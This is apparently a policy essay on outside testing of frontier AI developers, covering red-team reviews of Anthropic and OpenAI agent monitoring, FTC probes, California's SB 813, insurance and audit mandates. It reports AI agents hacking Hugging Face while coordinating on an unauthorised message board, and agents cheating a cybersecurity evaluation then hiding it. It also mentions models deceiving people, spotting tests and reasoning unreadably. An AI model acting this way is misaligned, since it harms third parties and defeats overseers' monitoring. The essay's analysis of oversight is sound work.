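In 2026 a few developers let outsiders examine their internal systems as well as their models. A METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the security and monitoring around the AI agents Anthropic uses internally. Anthropic gave him substantial access to its systems and made staff available to answer questions. He found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic had fixed by the time METR (2026) described the exercise in March. METR said none of the vulnerabilities severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published report on sabotage risk.

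This is among the clearest cases of a developer fixing faults because of outside scrutiny. The faults were in the systems around the model, so an ordinary test of the model could not have found them. The scrutiny covered only some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems, so it provides little evidence about the rest.

For its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers February and March 2026, METR also asked several developers for evidence at the same time. Participating companies shared models and internal information, which METR combined with its own tests and public documents to judge whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to do so. A developer that wanted only favourable publicity would have had little reason to join a study that could reach this conclusion.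 But METR could use only the models and internal information that participants chose to share, and the report can't show how companies that stayed out would have fared.

Outside access can also follow an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days, coordinating on an unauthorised message board. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, then worked at OpenAI's offices for six days to form their own view of how the agents had behaved. OpenAI could redact their report, which could weaken readers' trust in it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) therefore opens by stating that, except where the text says so, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers can then know whether the investigators think the missing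 material matters, even though they can't see it.

OpenAI gave outsiders deeper access for a separate review that began on 21 July. For three weeks, one person from METR and one from Redwood tested the system OpenAI uses to watch its internal agents for misbehaviour. They could read OpenAI's internal code and documents and the monitoring system's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). The testers found gaps and described them in a 61-page report for OpenAI's staff. METR published a shorter account in October.

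OpenAI then said it had fixed all the faults affecting its production safeguards, although METR had not checked this, as Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) reported. OpenAI also widened its monitoring. The review probably contributed to these improvements, but OpenAI was already changing the system when the review began, and the reviewers did not assess those changes. Finding out whether the repairs worked would require another outside review, which OpenAI is free to refuse.

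Longer arrangements have been harder to secure. Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee, and on 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, for a first phase. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to invite them without being forced to, but argued that the agreements fell short of employee-level access. OpenAI said the agreements met its commitments under the White House accord, and did not mention Altman's pledge in its announcement. Mowshowitz and OpenAI could both be right, since the accord's terms are less demanding than the pledge. Mowshowitz hopes the first phase will lead to employee-level access.

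### When a broken promise becomes a legal problem

A developer that breaks a voluntary promise about testing may violate the law if it has misled its customers. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Broadly, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. A company that falsely claims to have tested its products can therefore violate the ban even if no law requires the testing.

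The agency has long used this power against companies that break their privacy promises. Facebook settled one such case in 2012 by accepting an order that restricted how it handled users' data, which turned a voluntary promise into a legal duty. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can seek penalties if the company later violates an order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the 2012 order.

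If a developer advertised that independent experts test every model before release, and then released one that no outsider had tested, the FTC could point to a specific false statement. It would have a much harder case against a developer that had promised only to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", because almost any conduct fits those words. Developers therefore have a legal reason to make vague promises, or to keep precise ones out of their advertising. They can also openly withdraw a promise before they stop keeping it.

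The FTC would also have to show that the claim mattered to customers. This is easy if the outside test was about leaks of customers' own data. If it was about biological weapons, a developer might argue that nobody chose the product because of the test. Consumer protection law, like the market, is therefore likely to be weaker when the risk isn't mainly to customers.

In late September 2026, the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic amid scrutiny of AI security incidents that had not previously been public (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). The agency confirmed that it was looking at these and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. In October it sent both companies formal demands for documents (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*; CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic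 and OpenAI over safety incidents*). A person familiar with the inquiry told Axios that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports*). Later that month the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

Such demands are a way of gathering evidence before a possible lawsuit, and do not mean that either company has broken the law. The request for marketing materials is most relevant to voluntary promises, because it would let the agency compare what the companies told customers with their internal records, which could include reports from outside testers. A developer that expects an investigator to read such a report has more reason to fix the faults the testers found, but also more reason not to commission a candid report.

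## Rewards that stop short of a duty: legal protection, insurance and procurement

Governments and insurers can make developers less reluctant to commission outside tests by rewarding those that do. A legislature can protect these developers in court, an insurer can charge them less, and a government department can buy only from them. Developers are still free to decline, and will compare the reward with the cost of the test.

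California tried to offer developers legal protection in a bill, SB 813. Its history shows how hard it is to make such protection both attractive to developers and fair to the people they injure.

### The protection California first proposed

In March 2025, state senator Jerry McNerney replaced the text of SB 813, then a bill about occupational therapists' records, with a scheme for certifying AI, as the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. The state's attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. These were first called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, and later drafts renamed them IVOs. Each body seeking designation would have to submit a plan for auditing developers and for reducing dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

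The bill did not require developers to seek a certificate, but it gave those who obtained one an affirmative defence. A defendant would defeat a claim for personal injury or property damage by proving that the AI was certified at the time of the injury. The only exception was for intentional misconduct. The law firm Pillsbury called the defence a "certification shield". The bill's sponsor, the non-profit Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

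### One lawsuit under six rules

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of the bill for its April hearing, gives the example of a developer that obtains a certificate for driving software and sells the software to a company that runs self-driving cars. The company notices serious safety problems but still puts the cars on the road, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Suppose the developer was also careless, because it had barely tested the software at night, and the pedestrian's family sues both companies.

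In an ordinary negligence case, the family has to prove that a defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the death. The defendants can offer the certificate as evidence of care. Immunity would stop the case before anyone examined the companies' conduct. An affirmative defence puts the burden of proof on the defendants, but the March draft required them to prove only that the software held a certificate on the day of the accident.

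A rebuttable presumption protects a defendant less than an affirmative defence does. The court starts by assuming that the developer took reasonable care, and the family can overturn that assumption with evidence. McNerney agreed to replace the affirmative defence with such a presumption. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption could overcome it. The presumption covered only developers, so the car company would have lost its protection.

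*H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (Maisva, 2026) describes a much stronger presumption in an Ohio bill, HB 628. The family would need "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than civil courts usually apply, that a defendant caused the injury by doing one of several listed things. The list includes acting recklessly, misleading the IVO and failing to make a correction that the IVO had ordered, but not ordinary carelessness. The presumption would apply only if the injury arose from a risk that the IVO was licensed to check and had checked for that model.

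| Rule | The family's case against the careless developer | The family's case against the car company, which knew of the problems |
|---|---|---|
| No special protection | Wins by proving carelessness | Wins by proving carelessness |
| Immunity | Loses | Loses |
| Affirmative defence (SB 813, March 2025) | Loses without proof of intentional misconduct | Loses without proof of intentional misconduct |
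| Rebuttable presumption (SB 813, May 2025) | Wins if its evidence of carelessness overcomes the presumption | Wins by proving carelessness |
| Stronger presumption (Ohio HB 628) | Probably loses, unless the developer also misled the IVO or ignored its orders | May win with clear and convincing evidence of recklessness |
| SB 813 as signed in September 2026 | Wins by proving carelessness; the court may consider an audit | Wins by proving carelessness; the court may consider an audit |

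The May 2025 presumption would have changed less than its name suggests. A family suing for negligence already has to produce evidence of carelessness, and the same evidence could have overcome the presumption. It would probably have mainly helped developers defeat weak claims early.

Ohio's presumption would matter more, but it is not law. A committee of the Ohio House of Representatives heard *House Bill 628* (2026) on 3 and 11 March 2026. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission expected the bill to affect very few lawsuits in the near term because the technology is so new.

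### The Judiciary Committee's objections

The California Senate Judiciary Committee described the March draft as "near total immunity" and objected that it removed a reason to be careful. The prospect of paying damages normally pushes a company to test its products and watch for new faults. A developer with a certificate would gain little by doing more than the certifier required. Its customers would have a reason not to look for faults, since a company that knew of no danger could hardly have intended the harm. In the pedestrian's case, the bill's only penalty would fall on the certifier, which could lose its designation.

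The committee also imagined a certified companion chatbot that encouraged a user to commit suicide. A separate bill that year, SB 243, gave families a right to sue in such cases, and the certificate would have blocked their claims. A coalition of consumer and children's groups gave the more extreme example of an armed drone that accidentally shoots down a passenger plane. They argued that the drone's developer would keep its protection even if the attorney general had already started to remove the certifier's designation.

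Other objections were about supervision. The attorney general had to designate at least one certifier, could not change a certifier's plan, and would rely mostly on the certifier's audits of itself to learn whether it was independent. The committee also worried that certifiers competing for clients would lower their standards. Business groups opposed the bill for different reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" were too vague, and TechNet, a technology trade group, wanted the state to rely on established standards bodies.

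The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that a company can already argue in court that it met its duty of care by following a good standard. A special defence would therefore make the most difference when the certifier's standard was too low, which is when injured people most need to sue. This is a strong argument, but it overlooks that a careful developer may spend years and a great deal of money winning a case that a certificate would have ended at once. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* defended the draft partly because it would make the law more predictable for developers. The foundation also warned legislators against letting private certifiers gain coercive powers without government oversight.

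### What California enacted

The Judiciary Committee approved the amended bill by 10 votes to 0, but the Appropriations Committee held it back on 23 May 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). McNerney revived the bill in January 2026 without the presumption. The new draft would have created a state commission to designate IVOs and advise agencies that buy AI. TechNet still opposed the bill and now complained that it "lacks clear incentives", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

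A June draft of SB 813 directed the commission to write minimum standards for complying with state law and a second kind of standard that would let developers show they did substantially more. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven commissioners could know enough about every field that uses AI (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2026). Legislators dropped the commission and both kinds of standard in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026.

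The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and McNerney's office describes it as a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish requirements for organisations that want to become IVOs, and to set criteria for choosing them and procedures for suspending or removing them. The agency must consider each applicant's expertise, methods and independence from the companies it assesses, and must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. IVOs will report every year to the agency and the legislature, starting at least 12 months after designation. If the agency takes until the deadline, the first reports will not appear before 2029.

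These requirements apply to the assessors, and the act does not oblige any developer to hire an IVO. A companion act, AB 1405, covers the registration of AI auditors.

Very little of the liability benefit remains in the act. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The developer in the pedestrian's case could therefore point to its audit, as it probably could have without the act. The clause might also help the family, for instance if the auditor had warned about night driving. Under another clause, failing to meet a standard does not in itself make anyone liable. This spares developers a new risk, but it gives those that accept testing no advantage over those that refuse.

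Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported both acts, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, feared that a separate Californian regime would add to conflicting rules. OpenAI's support shows that a developer can favour such a scheme even if it offers no legal protection. It is weaker evidence that developers will pay for the audits, because supporting a voluntary scheme commits them to little.

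A legislature that wanted to restore the reward would probably have to choose between a protection too weak to attract developers and one strong enough to deprive their victims of compensation. Suppose a developer's models cause $10 million of harm a year, the courts make it pay all of that, and a certificate costs $1 million. A protection that defeats one claim in twenty would save the developer only $500,000, so it wouldn't buy the certificate. One that defeats nine claims in ten would save it $9 million, but that money would have gone to people it had injured. If certification also halved the harm to $5 million, there would be fewer victims, but most would get nothing. The developer would pay $500,000 and the victims would bear the other $4.5 million.

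### Insurance

An insurer can reward testing without any new law. Suppose a careful developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss, and a careless developer has a 1 in 100 chance. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, their premiums would be $1 million and $10 million. If the insurer cannot tell them apart, it has to charge each about $5.5 million. The careful developer may then drop its cover, leaving the insurer with a careless client that pays too little. If an outside assessment reliably showed which developer was careful, the insurer could cut that developer's premium by $4.5 million. Brundage and colleagues estimate that moderately deep audits start at about $1 million, so the careful developer would have good reason to buy one.

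Insurers usually estimate such chances from past claims. Frontier AI has no record of catastrophes, so insurers need other evidence about each developer. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that insurers have no trusted third-party basis for judging catastrophic risks, and that licensed IVOs would help an insurance market emerge. Freedman runs Fathom, which has promoted IVOs from the start, but Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* similarly says that without independent evaluation of models, underwriters are "pricing uncertainty instead of risk".

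Outside assessment would solve only part of this problem. A tester can find that a model would help a novice make a pathogen, or that one developer monitors its models less well than another, but cannot tell the insurer how likely anyone is to attempt an attack this year. Assessments are therefore better suited to ranking developers and setting conditions for cover than to calculating an exact premium.

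Many insurers have responded to the uncertainty by withdrawing cover. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked American state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies, and regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that by November 2026 exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies. Law360 reported in *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* that some British insurers were instead adding explicit AI cover.

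*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. Insurers expressly covered some losses and excluded others. Coverage for a third group was uncertain under older policies that do not mention AI.

Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* describes a few specialists that sell separate AI policies. Munich Re offers performance warranties to AI developers and to businesses that use AI internally. Since January 2026, Testudo has covered larger businesses that deploy generative AI. Armilla, which launched its cover in 2025, requires ongoing assessments of a model's quality, so its policy comes closest to rewarding a developer for testing. These products seem to be mainly for businesses whose AI makes costly mistakes. They give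 a frontier developer little reason to test whether its model could help someone build a weapon.

Limited liability weakens the incentive further. Shareholders can lose their investment in a company, but they do not normally have to pay its remaining debts. Suppose an uninsured developer worth $10 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer can lose only $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $10 million a year. It has no financial reason to pay $100 million a year for full cover, or even $50 million with a 50% discount.

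Anthropic acknowledged a related limit in its IPO filing, warning that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). It also disclosed that insurance had not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a small sum compared with the losses in a catastrophe.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes that the US government license independent verification organizations (IVOs) and prepare a financial backstop for catastrophic losses that strike many policyholders at once. It models the backstop on the Price-Anderson Act, which combines private insurance for nuclear plants with a shared industry fund and a cap on liability. A backstop could help compensate victims, but it would also relieve developers of part of the cost of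 a disaster, so the government would need to make outside assessment a condition of the protection.

The main weakness of insurance as a reward is that an insurer has a financial stake only in the losses it has agreed to pay. If a policy pays at most $500 million, the insurer has little reason to find out whether an accident would cost $1 billion or $100 billion. It may therefore ask for an assessment that covers common, moderate losses in detail and catastrophes hardly at all.

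### Government purchasing

A government can also make testing a condition of its own contracts. Before buying a model, a department can demand a report from an independent laboratory and specify what the laboratory must examine. The contract can require new tests whenever the developer changes the model and allow the department to cancel if the developer refuses. A developer that expects to earn $20 million from the contract will pay $1 million for a test, but one that expects to earn $500,000 will not bid. A strict condition may therefore drive away small suppliers unless the government pays for the testing.

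The condition can have effects beyond the sale, because a developer that has paid for a test can show the result to private customers at little extra cost. A large government contract could therefore fund the first tests in a market like that of the five developers, where testing can continue once buyers expect it.

California has had difficulty setting rules for state purchases of AI. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 892, which would have required the state's technology department to write a purchasing standard for automated decision systems and barred agencies from buying such systems until the standard existed. Governor Newsom vetoed it, warning of "implementation delays and higher expenses for critical projects", as quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The January 2026 draft of SB 813 would have provided advice to agencies that buy AI, but the signed act contains no purchasing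 rule. An agency could still ask bidders for an IVO's report.

Newsom's veto reflects a conflict of interest within government, because the department that is supposed to enforce the condition also needs the product. If only two or three developers can supply it, officials with a deadline may waive the test. Like the bank that wanted a model for its help desk, a department may also check only for faults that would affect its own work.

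Procurement's main weakness is that it influences only developers that want the government's business, and a reckless developer with enough other customers can forgo government contracts. Purchasing conditions do not affect developers that sell only to consumers and private businesses, or those that give away their model weights. They also do not cover models that a company uses only internally, or versions that it sells to other customers with weaker safeguards.

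## When a legal duty is needed

Legal protection, cheaper insurance and government contracts may not persuade a developer with plenty of private customers to let third parties test its models, but a legislature can require it to. The argument for a legal requirement has four premises: the harm falls mainly on outsiders, a developer that tests its models when its rivals don't is at a competitive disadvantage, the riskiest developers are the least likely to volunteer, and some of the harm may be irreversible. Some of these premises are better supported than others, and each supports a somewhat different law.

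### The argument for compulsion

Suppose a thorough outside test costs a developer $1 million and prevents $20 million of expected harm. The developer would have borne only $500,000 of that harm, through lost sales and lawsuits. The rest would have fallen on other people, such as the patients of a hacked hospital. The developer loses $500,000 by testing, although society gains $19 million.

A legislature could instead make the developer pay for all the harm it causes. Senator Josh Hawley described this as "if you break it, you pay for it" at a hearing on 30 September 2026 (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified, thought existing law might already cover some accidents but would produce "a lot of confusing case law". He urged Congress to consider strict liability for deaths, injuries and damage to critical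 infrastructure. The developer would then have to pay even if it had been careful. Liability works well when victims can trace the harm to a model and the developer can afford to pay, but a duty to test doesn't depend on either condition.

A developer that expects a bad result has the most to lose by inviting testers, so a voluntary system will tend to miss the models that most need testing. Recent evidence weakly supports this. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, and none had publicly named an outside tester for the model the institute examined. But the index marks companies down for disclosing little, so their grades may partly reflect poor disclosure rather than riskier models.

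Irreversible harm is the best reason to act before a release. A developer that has published its model's weights can't recall them the way a car maker recalls a faulty car, because anyone may have kept a copy. Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Khan (2026) makes a similar point in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law. Khan accepts that disclosure and liability may be enough for most risks, but notes that damages paid after a catastrophe do not undo it. The case for compulsion is weaker when a mistake is minor and reversible, such as a chatbot booking the wrong flight, because a legislature can leave customers and courts to correct it.

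### Two developers and a fine

Competition can stop developers from testing even when they would all be better off if everyone tested. Suppose two developers are about to release rival models, and an outside test would delay each release. If both test, they release equally late and earn 3 each. If only one tests, its rival reaches customers first and earns 4, while the developer that tested earns nothing. If neither tests, accidents and distrust shrink the market and each earns 1.

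| One developer's profit | If its rival tests | If its rival skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| It tests | 3 | 0 |
| It skips the test | 4 | 1 |

A developer that skips testing gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if its rival tests, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival doesn't. Each developer therefore skips testing regardless of what it expects the other to do, and both get 1 when they could have gotten 3 by both testing.

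Skipping the test earns a developer 1 more than testing, whether or not its rival tests, so an expected penalty of more than 1 makes testing the better choice in both cases. With an expected penalty of 1.5, for example, a developer whose rival tests gets 3 by testing and 2.5 by skipping. If the rival skips, the developer gets 0 by testing and loses 0.5 by skipping. Both developers therefore test, neither pays the penalty, and each earns 3. A developer can thus have a sound commercial reason to ask for a law that would penalize it for skipping.

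The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. If a regulator catches one breach in four, the fine must exceed 4, which is more than either developer can earn. If it catches half, a fine just above 2 is enough. Better inspection can therefore replace very large fines, which is useful because a company can't pay more than it has.

SB 315, a 2026 Illinois law, shows why the type of breach matters. It will require annual audits of large frontier developers, with penalties of up to $3 million, according to NetChoice (2026), a trade association that opposed it. The state will easily notice if a developer has no audit, and $3 million is more than Brundage and colleagues expect a limited or moderate audit to cost. Hiding the worst records from the auditor is much harder to detect. If the state caught one such case in four, the expected penalty would be at most $750,000.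 A developer might well expect to lose more than that if a candid audit delayed a major release.

Two developers that compete for years could in theory keep testing without a law. Each would test as long as the other did, and stop for good if the other skipped testing. Skipping would then gain a developer 1 in the first year and lose it 2 in every later year, so both would keep testing if they valued each year's profit at more than a third of the previous year's. But each would have to know whether the other had tested, and confidential contracts often hide this. The arrangement would also fail if a newcomer never joined it, or if one developer believed that its next model would decide the race. And the developers would do only as much testing as suited them, since the hospital's patients have no say in the arrangement.

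Such an agreement could also create a competition problem. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks for legal certainty so that developers can share safety information. Khan replies that the law has good precedents for sharing narrow facts about cyberattacks, but that rivals could use a broader permission to coordinate the timing and capabilities of their model releases.

### A voluntary programme without sanctions

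Researchers have been able to measure the chemical industry's attempt to regulate itself. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the industry's reputation. By the end of the decade the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, had launched a programme called Responsible Care. Its members promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. The programme had no explicit sanctions for members that ignored them.

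King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, starting before the programme began and continuing well into it. They used the reports of toxic releases that American plants must file with the federal government, and gave more weight to more toxic chemicals. They also estimated how much a plant of a given size and industry would normally release, so that they could test whether members' plants were becoming cleaner relative to similar plants elsewhere.

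Members improved no faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. They also found that dirtier companies were more likely to join, which casts some doubt on the assumption that the riskiest firms stay out. A company with a poor record may value a public sign of good conduct more than others do, as long as it has to do little to get it. xAI, for example, signed the White House commitment in September 2026, a few months after its failing grade. A voluntary programme can therefore fail because risky developers stay out or because they join without changing what they do.

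The study can't show what members would have done without the programme, since companies chose whether to join. Pollution also differs from catastrophic AI risk because plants release it every year, so researchers can measure it. Even so, they could measure it only because a law compelled members and non-members to report their releases in the same form. Frontier AI has no equivalent reporting duty, and even a modest one would help show whether voluntary testing works.

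### From persuasion to sanctions

Regulators can enforce a legal duty without punishing every breach. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argued that regulators should begin with persuasion and escalate only if a company fails to cooperate. Some managers obey the law because they think it right, and constant punishment turns their goodwill into resistance. Others weigh whether breaking the law would benefit them, and they exploit a regulator that only persuades. The regulator usually can't tell which kind of manager it is dealing with, so it starts gently and responds to what the company does.

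They pictured the available responses as a pyramid. Most cases stay at the wide base, where the regulator advises and persuades. Above that come warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of a licence and then its loss. When the company complies, the regulator moves back down. The severe sanctions at the top make persuasion work at the bottom, because a company that knows refusal will bring heavier sanctions has a reason to cooperate early. The steps in between matter because companies know that a regulator whose only sanction is closure will seldom dare to use it.

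For a frontier developer, the first step might be a request to explain a missing test. Later steps could be a public warning, a fine, an outside monitor inside the company and an order to stop the release. In the two-developer example, starting with a request does no harm as long as a developer that keeps refusing expects to lose more than 1 by the end.

OpenAI's blueprint leaves out the top of this pyramid. It would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, but CAISI could only recommend changes. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that the duty would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests extending the deadline for a limited time instead of automatically permitting release. A House draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan expects shortages of experts and classified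 computing facilities to limit what that money can buy more than the supply of ordinary computing power does.

OpenAI wants developers to stay responsible for release decisions and does not want a "single institutional gatekeeper". Khan considers the worry about a government censor legitimate, but thinks that removing the only firm way to stop a release reduces safety. Anthropic's framework, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests.

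Escalation also takes time, and a developer may release a model while the regulator is still sending letters. A patient approach suits late paperwork or an incomplete audit, but is much less suitable when a model might help someone make a pathogen. In that case, the regulator would need the power to go straight to a temporary stop.

### Requiring audits before standards exist

Many opponents of mandatory audits argue that nobody yet knows how to do them. NetChoice told Illinois legislators in May 2026 that frontier safety audits had no recognised standards, no certified auditors and no settled method. It also complained that SB 315 would forbid "unreasonable catastrophic risk" without defining it, and asked whether a 0.1% or 0.01% chance of catastrophe would be reasonable. It wanted the state to study whether audits were feasible before requiring them.

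*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, answers that the audit duty does not begin until 2028 and that the law will encourage people to become auditors. This is plausible, since few firms will train specialists when there are no clients for them. The centre also points out that auditors will only check whether a developer follows its own published safety framework. They do not need an agreed measure of acceptable risk to check whether a company ran a test it promised to run.

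That reply works only if the framework contains specific commitments. The centre concedes that no one can meaningfully audit a statement such as "we may also solicit external expert input", and it wants other states to set minimum standards for frameworks. NetChoice's objection is therefore strong against an assessment of whether a framework is adequate, but weak against an audit of whether a developer follows it.

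Khan doubts that a deadline will produce the missing definitions on time. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, and four years later officials still hadn't settled what counts as a reportable incident. Experts have no agreed way to measure whether a model could escape human control or how far AI is speeding up its own development, yet both are central to OpenAI's blueprint. OpenAI also wants Congress to override state laws that cover the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress did so before CAISI had working methods, the state rules would disappear before anything could replace them. Congress could avoid this by leaving the state laws in force until the federal system is working.

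The shortage of private auditors matters less if government officials assess the models. Khan notes that governments usually turn to private assessors when they have more assessments than they can handle, as in the American programme that checks the security of cloud services. But there are only about five frontier developers. Government assessors could start sooner, would not depend on fees from the companies and could use classified information. Khan accepts that a mixed system may make sense as the number of models grows. Government assessors, however, have a conflict of interest when the same government wants to buy the models.

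### Tests that models can recognise or cheat

A legal duty to pass a test gives developers a reason to train for the test, especially if the law makes release depend on the score. They can train a model on similar questions until its score improves, while it keeps the dangerous ability in forms that the questions don't cover.

Models can also undermine a test on their own. Chris Painter, METR's president, told the Senate hearing that OpenAI's agents had found ways to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation and then spent days trying to hide it. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, testified that researchers already see models knowingly deceive people while pursuing other goals. A model that recognises a safety test might behave well only during the test.

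Testers can often catch such behaviour by reading the model's written reasoning, but this may not last. Hobbhahn said researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in a form people could not fully understand. Researchers could train other models to interpret it, but he called that a "very brittle solution". *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also reports doubts about the state of the science as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with outside evaluators.

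These problems affect voluntary tests at least as much as compulsory ones, so they don't favor voluntary testing, but they are a reason not to base a law on one score. Testers with access to training records, versions without safeguards and the model's reasoning are less likely to miss a dangerous ability or report one that isn't there. Hobbhahn recommended independent evaluation throughout development and continued monitoring after release. A developer is unlikely to grant all of this voluntarily, so the weakness of simple tests partly strengthens the case for compulsion. But a legal duty that a few weeks of questions would satisfy could do harm by making people trust the result too much.

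### Who pays and where the work goes

NetChoice argues that large companies can absorb the cost of audits more easily than start-ups. Khan compares the duty to a "tollbooth" that a young company reaches just as it tries to enter the frontier market. Whether the duty protects established developers depends on where the law sets the threshold and who pays.

The Illinois law applies only to developers with $500 million in revenue whose models also pass a very high computing threshold, according to the Daily Herald in suburban Chicago. An audit costing $1 million would take 0.2% of the smallest covered company's revenue. Staff time and delay would add to that, but the total burden is not large. However, the revenue threshold would let a start-up with rich investors and few sales train a very dangerous model without an audit. A legislature that cared mainly about preventing catastrophe could base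 the threshold on capability instead and help small companies pay for audits.

NetChoice also warned that investors and researchers would leave Illinois for states with clearer rules or none. But if the law covers every model offered to the state's residents, moving a laboratory doesn't help a developer much, because the developer would also have to stop serving those residents to avoid the law. Complying with many separate state laws could still be costly. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer warned that a patchwork of state laws would divert money from safety, and argued that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

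Foreign competition is harder to deal with. In the two-developer example, an American duty does not affect a Chinese rival that skips the test, so the American developer could still end up with 0. At the Senate hearing, Gary Peters worried that slower development would put the United States at a disadvantage, and Joni Ernst said that China would not pause if America did. Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet and social media, would let rogue AI agents operate freely.

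Gallego's point is reasonable, but it doesn't show that China would require tests like the American ones. How much an American developer would lose depends on the length of the delay and on whether the developer competes with foreign models for the same customers. A three-week test is a much smaller handicap than a pause in development. The United States could also apply the duty to foreign models sold there, although it would struggle to enforce it for models whose weights anyone can download.

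### Audits that produce only paperwork

A company can satisfy an audit law on paper without becoming safer. NetChoice, a trade association that wants fewer duties on its industry, predicted that audits under SB 315 would become "theater" because auditors could not measure compliance with vague terms, and said that compliance would divert money from safety research. Some supporters of outside assessment have a similar worry. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system could overlook the main causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

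A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but it seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. It covers only tools that replace or substantially assist a human decision, so an employer can conclude that its own tool only informs the decision and needs no audit.

OpenAI's blueprint has a similar gap. A developer would write its own safety framework and transparency reports and decide what to remove from the public versions. The annual auditor would check whether the developer followed the framework, but not whether the reports were complete or the redactions justified. Khan proposes that developers file an unredacted copy with a regulator, and that someone other than the developer settle disputes over what to withhold.

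Legal duties can produce empty paperwork, but Responsible Care suggests that a voluntary system can also produce commitments without much improvement. The risk is therefore a reason for laws to specify what auditors must be able to see and what happens when they find a fault, rather than a reason to leave developers alone. Without a duty to repair faults, an auditor could report that a safeguard had failed and the developer could leave it as it was.

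### What the Hugging Face incident changed

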